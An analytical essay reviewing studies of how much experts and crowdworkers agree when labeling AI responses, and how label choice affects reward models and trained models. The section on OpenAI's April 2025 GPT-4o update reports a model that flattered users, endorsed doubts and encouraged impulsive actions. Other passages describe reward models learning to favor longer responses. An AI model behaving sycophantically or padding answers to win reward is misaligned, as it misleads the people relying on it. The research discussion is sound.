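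Kumar and colleagues also conclude that training crowdworkers does not close the gap, but their own figures are more encouraging. In one dataset, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training with feedback. On two of its three questions, a single worker agreed more with the median expert rating (0.70 and 0.37) than a typical pair of experts agreed with each other (0.53 and 0.29). On the third question, the worker's agreement was lower (0.51 against 0.76). The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because the median of three experts' ratings varies less than one expert's rating.

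Six questions also provide a check on validity. The people who had described their problems rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for the response made them feel, and the experts and crowdworkers estimated those feelings. On these questions, a typical pair of experts had a kappa between 0.55 and 0.65, but the experts' median kappa with the people themselves was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

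Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and people seeking support may both inflate their ratings to be polite, which would make the two groups look alike. But the questions were about how the response would make somebody feel, and the obvious reference standard for that is the person's own answer. The experts agreed on something else, perhaps how well the message met professional criteria.

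### Trained and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports how much experts agreed with one another about creative writing, and how much crowdworkers did. The experts were 28 people from graduate creative writing programs, and the crowdworkers were 516 college-educated general readers hired through Prolific. Readers saw two excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, one by a trained writer and the other by a language model. Without knowing which was which, they chose the excerpt closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

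In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model given instructions and examples** | | |
| Kappa within the group, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Kappa within the group, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the model's excerpt, style | 29% | 51% |
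| Chose the model's excerpt, quality | 27% | 57% |
| **Model fine-tuned on the author's works** | | |
| Kappa within the group, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Kappa within the group, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Chose the model's excerpt, style | 74% | 80% |
| Chose the model's excerpt, quality | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for the first condition are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For style, the trained readers favored the human excerpts by about 2.5 to 1, but their odds ratio of 0.16 could be misread as six to one. The ratio is the odds of choosing the model's excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the odds of choosing the model's excerpt.

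Trained readers agreed with one another more than general readers did on both questions and in both conditions. General readers still shared a weak preference. In the first condition they preferred the models' writing for quality, and with 516 readers that result is very unlikely to be chance. A preference this weak would seldom be visible from comparing two readers' answers, but it can be detected across several hundred.

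The trained readers agreed partly because they had a similar education. They had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own. A writing program that teaches people to avoid clichés also teaches them to mark clichés down when they read. In the first condition, trained readers tended to reject the excerpts that detection software rated most likely to be AI-written, and features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that tendency. General readers who don't mind clichés aren't making a factual mistake, as a labeler who misses a bug would be.

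After fine-tuning, the trained readers chose the model's excerpt for quality 58% of the time, and their kappa rose to 0.67. A shared habit of favoring either human or model writing could not produce so high a kappa when the choices divide almost evenly, so the readers must have been responding to the same features of particular excerpts. Their agreement doesn't show that those features make the prose better for other readers.

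### Three psychiatrists

Shared training did much less to bring about agreement among the psychiatrists recruited by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three of them rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on other examples.

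The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. For a single psychiatrist's scores, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the response communicates a chatbot's limits and advises professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor.

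The psychiatrists differed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). (The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first, but the paper's table puts hallucinations slightly higher.) Jafari and colleagues emphasize that experts disagreed most on the topics where safety is most important. The pattern is statistically significant, but the differences are small. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by 0.60 points on suicide and 0.46 on ADHD.

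In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C looked for responses that considered culture and social circumstances.

These priorities affected the scores for boundaries. C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects clinical philosophy, and that neither averaging nor a better rubric can remove it.

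The interviews support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. It assigns a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 to one with a clear statement of its role. A response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description, so two psychiatrists with the same philosophy might score it differently. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response identifies itself as an AI. Their philosophies differ on whether it should, and a separate question could record that.

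The account of C's philosophy also conflicts with the printed rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's harm scores were the highest, averaging more than 4.7, so on that scale C considered the responses the safest. Jafari and colleagues instead took the high scores to mean that C saw the most potential harm.

The ICCs are also an imperfect guide to agreement on preference labels, because this form of ICC counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If psychiatrist A scored two responses 5 and 4, and psychiatrist C scored them 3 and 2, the ICC would be only 0.20, although both would prefer the first response. A's average score was about half a point above C's overall and 1.7 points above it on boundaries, so differences in strictness must have lowered the reported ICCs.

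It doesn't explain everything. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while A's were much less so (0.40), which suggests that the two understood the qualities differently. C gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries, so C would tie about 85% of randomly chosen pairs (0.92 × 0.92) and express few preferences about boundaries.

No laypeople rated these responses. The study shows that psychiatrists can disagree badly, but not that they disagree more than crowdworkers would.

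### Physicians and other professionals

Physicians answered narrower questions for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of models on medical conversations, each deciding whether a response met a single written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and reports that OpenAI's paper puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

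Physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of the cases analyzed, nearly all of which had two physicians. OpenAI's lower range probably comes from a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, even though 77% of the answers were "met". Two physicians who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases, so 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians differed little in strictness. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. A yes-or-no question about a specific criterion gives raters less room to apply their own scale than a score from 1 to 5 does.

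Missing information mattered more. A separate group decision by physicians had classified some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians did not disagree more when the medicine itself was uncertain, possibly because they agreed that the response should admit the uncertainty. But when a patient asks whether a drug is safe without listing her other medicines, physicians may judge the response differently because one imagines a healthy adult and another imagines someone on blood thinners.

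Borgohain and Mariathas found that this classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the case, and they could not tell how much of that came from momentary lapses because no physician judged the same case twice.

Professionals in other fields agree at a similar rate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic work tasks, had professionals compare unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Although the graders spent more than an hour on average on each comparison, they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed 73% of the time on one set of short summaries, but the professionals had a harder task because they often weighed style and layout as well as correctness.

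### The same expert three months later

Experts can't agree reliably with one another if each scores the same item differently at different times. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored computer-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to rescore some of the proposals.

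The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, rose by one point in 37.5% and fell by one point in 25%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could describe as few as eight scores, and the researchers do not report the number. Experts' scores can therefore change, but these figures are a poor estimate of how often they do. A one-point change also might not alter which of two proposals an expert prefers.

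Lin and colleagues then tested whether experts could explain their own standards. They adapted a small language model to predict each expert's scores, first with a description of the expert's background and then with the expert's written criteria as well. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one.

The researchers suggest that some expert judgement can't be put into words, or that the experts were rationalizing when they wrote their criteria after scoring. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria. In the empathy study, a much stronger model received a written account of good empathic communication and a few examples scored by experts. Its median kappa with the median expert was 0.60, so at least some expert standards can be written down well enough for others to apply.

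### Comparing the figures

| Study | Task | Who agreed | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Rate empathy in conversations | Two experts | Weighted kappa, median | 0.58 |
| | | Crowd average and median expert | Weighted kappa, median | 0.33 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Choose the better or more faithful excerpt | Trained readers | Kappa | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| | | General readers | Kappa | 0.08 to 0.26 |
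| Jafari and colleagues | Score mental health responses from 1 to 5 | Psychiatrists | ICC | 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Decide whether a response meets a criterion | Physicians | Share of cases without a split | 77.5% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare professional work | People in the occupation | Agreement rate | 71% |
| Lin and colleagues | Score business proposals | An expert and the same expert later | Share of scores unchanged | 37.5% |

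The figures in the last column measure agreement in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the professions. The physicians' 77.5% converts to about 0.36 on the same kind of scale as the trained readers' kappas. The psychiatrists' ICC is lower when some raters are stricter than others, a difference that would not affect a choice between two responses.

The studies also used different material. The empathy study had supportive messages written by ordinary people of varying skill, whereas the psychiatrists rated chatbot responses that were mostly harmless. Any measure of agreement that compares disagreement with the overall spread of scores will be lower when the items are much alike.

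Only the writing study measures agreement within both groups. Its trained readers agreed with one another far more than its general readers did, but the general readers had no training for the task. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, trained labelers agreed with one another about as often as researchers did. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from a shared understanding of the task, which crowdworkers can also acquire.

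### Where experts converge

Experts agree most when they can point to what they are judging. In the empathy study, they agreed well on whether the helper gave practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), since both are visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether the helper communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29), which requires guessing what the helper had understood.

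To agree, raters also need the same information about the person the response is for. Psychiatrist B noted that the same response might suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine the patient. The HealthBench figures fit this explanation, because physicians disagreed about twice as often on prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording. A developer can fix missing information more easily than a difference in philosophy, by adding the patient's age, history and other medicines to the prompt.

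Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. OpenAI's researchers agreed less often when the summaries were more alike.

The trained readers agreed about which writing was good, even though good writing is harder to identify than a piece of advice. Their shared education probably helped, but the psychiatrists had a shared education too. One difference is that readers can see the whole excerpt they are judging, while the value of a mental health response depends on what an unseen person does over the following months.

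Experts can still agree on a question about an unseen person if they all judge by the message. The communication experts did so when they estimated how understood or cared for people would feel, but their estimates were only weakly related to what those people reported. Developers need to put such questions to the person who received the response, however well the experts agree.

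## Whether the choice of standard changes the trained model

Most of the studies so far compare one group's labels with another's. A developer choosing between physicians and crowdworkers also needs to know whether the choice will change the finished model. It may not, because some errors in the labels cancel out during training, but the model learns others.

### Random flips and shared habits

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses, each with one better response, and two sets of labels that are each 80% accurate. In the first set, the errors are random. In the second, the labelers chose the worse response in all 2,000 pairs where it was much longer, and the better response in every other pair.

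In the first set, labelers choose the better response 80% of the time for every kind of pair. The usual training method pushes the difference between two responses' scores toward the log odds of the choice, which here is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. Perfect labels would produce a bigger difference but the same order, so with enough pairs the reward model ranks the responses correctly. In the second set, labelers always choose a much longer response, whatever its quality. The reward model learns to score much longer responses higher, and more labels from the same people reinforce this bias.

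Training the language model on these scores makes the second problem worse. Adding words is easier than adding substance, so the model may pad its answers to prompts of every kind. The copying models of 2019 probably came from a shared habit like this. But OpenAI's 2020 attempts to improve its reward model by filtering labels failed, as we would expect if most of the errors were random.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average gap between a model's scores for the two responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa, a small model, and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger one. The ranking can stay the same when the gap shrinks. If labelers had originally picked the better response 95% of the time, the log odds of picking it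 would be 2.94. Swapping 16% of their labels would lower that share to 81% and the log odds to 1.42, about half, but the better response would still score higher.

Random errors still do some harm. In the same experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which left the labels with no information. The paper uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be strictly comparable. A reward model that can learn little from its labels may rely on length instead.

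*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in real preference data, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length. Correcting this is difficult because some prompts need a long answer. Two methods that weakened the link between length and score also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where labelers preferred the longer response.

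Working conditions may create shared errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) emphasizes that the same person may judge differently as conditions change. If a whole team works to a tight deadline, for example, its members may all start to judge responses by length or layout.

Experts' shared habits, such as physicians' attachment to an outdated warning, pass into the model in the same way.

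### Training on pairs that people agreed about

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Google researchers Gooding and Mansoor tested whether the pairs on which labelers agree make the best training data. They took pairs with more than one label from OpenAI's 2020 summarization data and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample.

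Labelers split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries about a road trip across the United States. In both summaries, the writer asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. On another pair, all 22 labelers chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. The other summary included the garbled sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me."

The researchers trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the full range of agreement learned fastest and became the most accurate, while the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. They then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries from another dataset, SummEval. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. In the table, "consistency" means factual agreement with the article.

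| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, they used the reward models to train a small summarizer and scored its output with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels again gave the best results, and the low-agreement model gave the worst. Training with the high-agreement model did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores.

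Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most on pairs where one summary is obviously worse, so high-agreement pairs may teach a reward model only superficial differences. A model can learn to reject garbled sentences without learning which of two competent summaries is better. They suggest producing the easy pairs automatically and having people label the difficult ones.

The results only weakly support this argument, though it is plausible. The high-agreement model had the best correlation for factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample was similar to the set covering the range of agreement, yet the models trained on them had consistency correlations of 0.69 and 0.35. If similar data can produce models this different, the smaller differences in the table may be chance. Nobody judged the final summaries, and ROUGE measures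 how closely they resemble the posters' own summaries, which OpenAI's labelers had often liked less than a model's.

The poor results from the low-agreement pairs are more convincing because they appeared in nearly every test. When labelers split evenly, a reward model can't learn from their votes which summary to score higher.

The experiment used older models and one workforce, so it doesn't compare experts with crowdworkers. But it suggests a risk in cleaning data by agreement. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which experts and crowdworkers agree will raise the agreement rate but may be left mostly with easy pairs.

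### Experiments that change the labels

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) claims that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. The direct test would train one model on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels of the same pairs. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, and HelpSteer3-Preference has no pairs that both groups labeled.

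The MultiPref dataset could be used to compare models trained on expert and crowdworker labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. But *ResponseRank* was testing a training method, so it mixed the two groups by drawing one of the four labels at random for each pair.

Three other relevant experiments changed the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then added each checked set to the training of a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

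| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain could be chance, since reward models trained on the three sets before anyone checked them differed by up to 0.6 points. The last gain is much larger and came without hiring different people, which supports the view that some of the experts' advantage in other studies comes from time and tools. However, the annotators could consult language models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' answers.

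In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) show how wrong labels can affect a medical model. They studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions that ask for a medical risk score based on a patient's notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts and a program to calculate the score. Ye and colleagues recomputed the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model that could search the web and run calculations, and kept an answer if at least four of five runs agreed.

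Physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the questions. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the old labels. The researchers trained the same model on each set of labels, and the version trained on the new labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher on the physician-labeled questions.

The effect is large, but it doesn't measure the value of training on physicians' labels, because software produced both training sets. It probably also overstates the usual difference, since the researchers chose the 50 questions from those on which the old and new labels disagreed most. The answer to each question is a particular score, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels that also involve taste.

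In the third experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. The source of the labels can therefore affect a model even when the number of labels is fixed, although none of these participants served as an expert.

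Ali and colleagues also report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. The amount of data may explain part of this difference. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so one majority rating per response would leave less than a third as many examples.

A proper comparison of experts and crowdworkers would need several thousand pairs, some with a known error in one response and others with two correct responses. Both groups would label every pair. The developer would train one reward model on a single expert label per pair and another on a single crowd label per pair, so that both models had the same number of labels. A third model would use all the crowd labels that the experts' fees could buy, with the extra labels covering additional pairs. A fourth would use labels from crowdworkers given the same pay, time and tools as the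 experts, to show how much of any difference comes from knowledge.

Neither group's labels should be the only test, because each model would have an advantage on labels from the group that supplied its training labels. The pairs with known errors could be used to test accuracy. For the other pairs, the people who wrote the prompts could choose between the finished language models' responses.

The test would also have to be large. With 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point, roughly the gain OpenAI got in 2020 from doubling its training data. A test of that size could easily miss a modest advantage for experts.

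### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which favorable ratings from users outweighed the doubts of experienced testers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

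The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse.

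Before the release, the results of the company's standard automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. These tests track users' ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the model.

Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease, which nobody had fully explained, against favorable numbers. It gave the numbers more weight and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

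Over the next two days, the company monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

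In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. An average rating across such varied users can hide a problem. OpenAI considered the update's behavior unsafe for people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice, not merely a poor fit for some users.

The ratings in this episode came from users, not crowdworkers. Crowdworkers follow instructions and usually compare two responses, while users click a thumb to rate a response to their own request, usually without comparing it with another, and many never rate at all. *Users as Annotators* (2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that companies can control the quality of hired annotators' work but have to infer how attentive users are. Crowdworkers may like flattery too, but this episode provides no evidence about them.

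The testers weren't domain experts either. They knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, so the dispute was between the designers' judgement and users' immediate reactions. The episode shows that users can rate a model favorably despite a serious problem, and that a few experienced people can notice signs of it. It doesn't show that training on the testers' labels would have produced a better model, because OpenAI used their impressions to decide on a release and nobody trained a model on them. OpenAI also didn't publish tests that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

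Users' feedback also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update. A person's quick rating of one response can differ from the same person's complaint after two days of use.

One possible precaution is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses. Lambert lists this as an open research question and credits it to John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT. A stranger has less reason to favor a response because it praises the author's business plan. But the stranger has to guess what the author wanted, so this precaution gives up the main advantage of asking users.

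### What a fixed budget buys

Expert labels can be expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle images as well as text, offered experts $250 an hour. Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000.

Suppose crowdworkers cost $25 an hour, experts cost $250 an hour, and both take 12 minutes per pair. A crowd label then costs $5 and an expert label costs $50, so $500,000 buys either 100,000 crowd labels or 10,000 expert labels. If experts are right 90% of the time, the better purchase depends on how accurate the crowdworkers are and whether their mistakes are independent.

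| Accuracy of one crowdworker | Independent votes needed to reach about 90% | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | $25 |
| 70% | 9 | $45 |
| 60% | About 40 | About $200 |

Under these assumptions, using crowdworkers costs less than using a single expert only if each crowdworker is right more than about 70% of the time. But extra votes don't correct mistakes that crowdworkers share, and the reward model will learn those mistakes.

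A developer doesn't have to bring every pair up to 90% accuracy, because a reward model can average errors over different pairs. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a less reliable one. They trained Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized language model, on questions with two possible answers, using the less reliable labels first and then the correct ones.

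| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, hundreds of cheap labels worked better than a few dozen good ones, which were too few to teach the model the task. With a medium budget, a mixture worked best. At $257, 90% of the labels were cheap, but they accounted for only about half of the cost. The largest budget covered enough good labels to train the model fully, and adding cheap ones no longer helped.

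If the same thresholds applied to preference labels, 10,000 expert labels would be more than enough to train a model without crowdworker labels. The thresholds may not apply, because the tasks had known answers and the cheap labels came from a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from people's. Mallen and Belrose also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer good labels, presumably because they have already learned more about the task.

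Adding cheap data can stop helping at much larger scales too. In an early version of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve the reward model. The researchers report that about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A developer can also buy expert labels for only some of the examples. Mallen and Belrose tried buying good labels for the questions the partly trained model was least certain about, and found that this can help when the budget allows only a few. But this method won't find the mistakes that crowdworkers share. A reward model that has learned to prefer well-explained code will confidently rank the Python function with the hidden bug higher, so the pair will never be sent to a programmer.

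To find such mistakes, the developer has to send experts a random sample of pairs. Having one expert and five crowdworkers label each of 500 pairs would cost $37,500 at the prices above, or 7.5% of the budget. If the two groups disagree mainly about code, the developer can hire programmers to label the code and use crowdworkers for the rest. If they disagree mainly about length and tone, where expertise often doesn't help, experts' labels may not be worth ten times the price.
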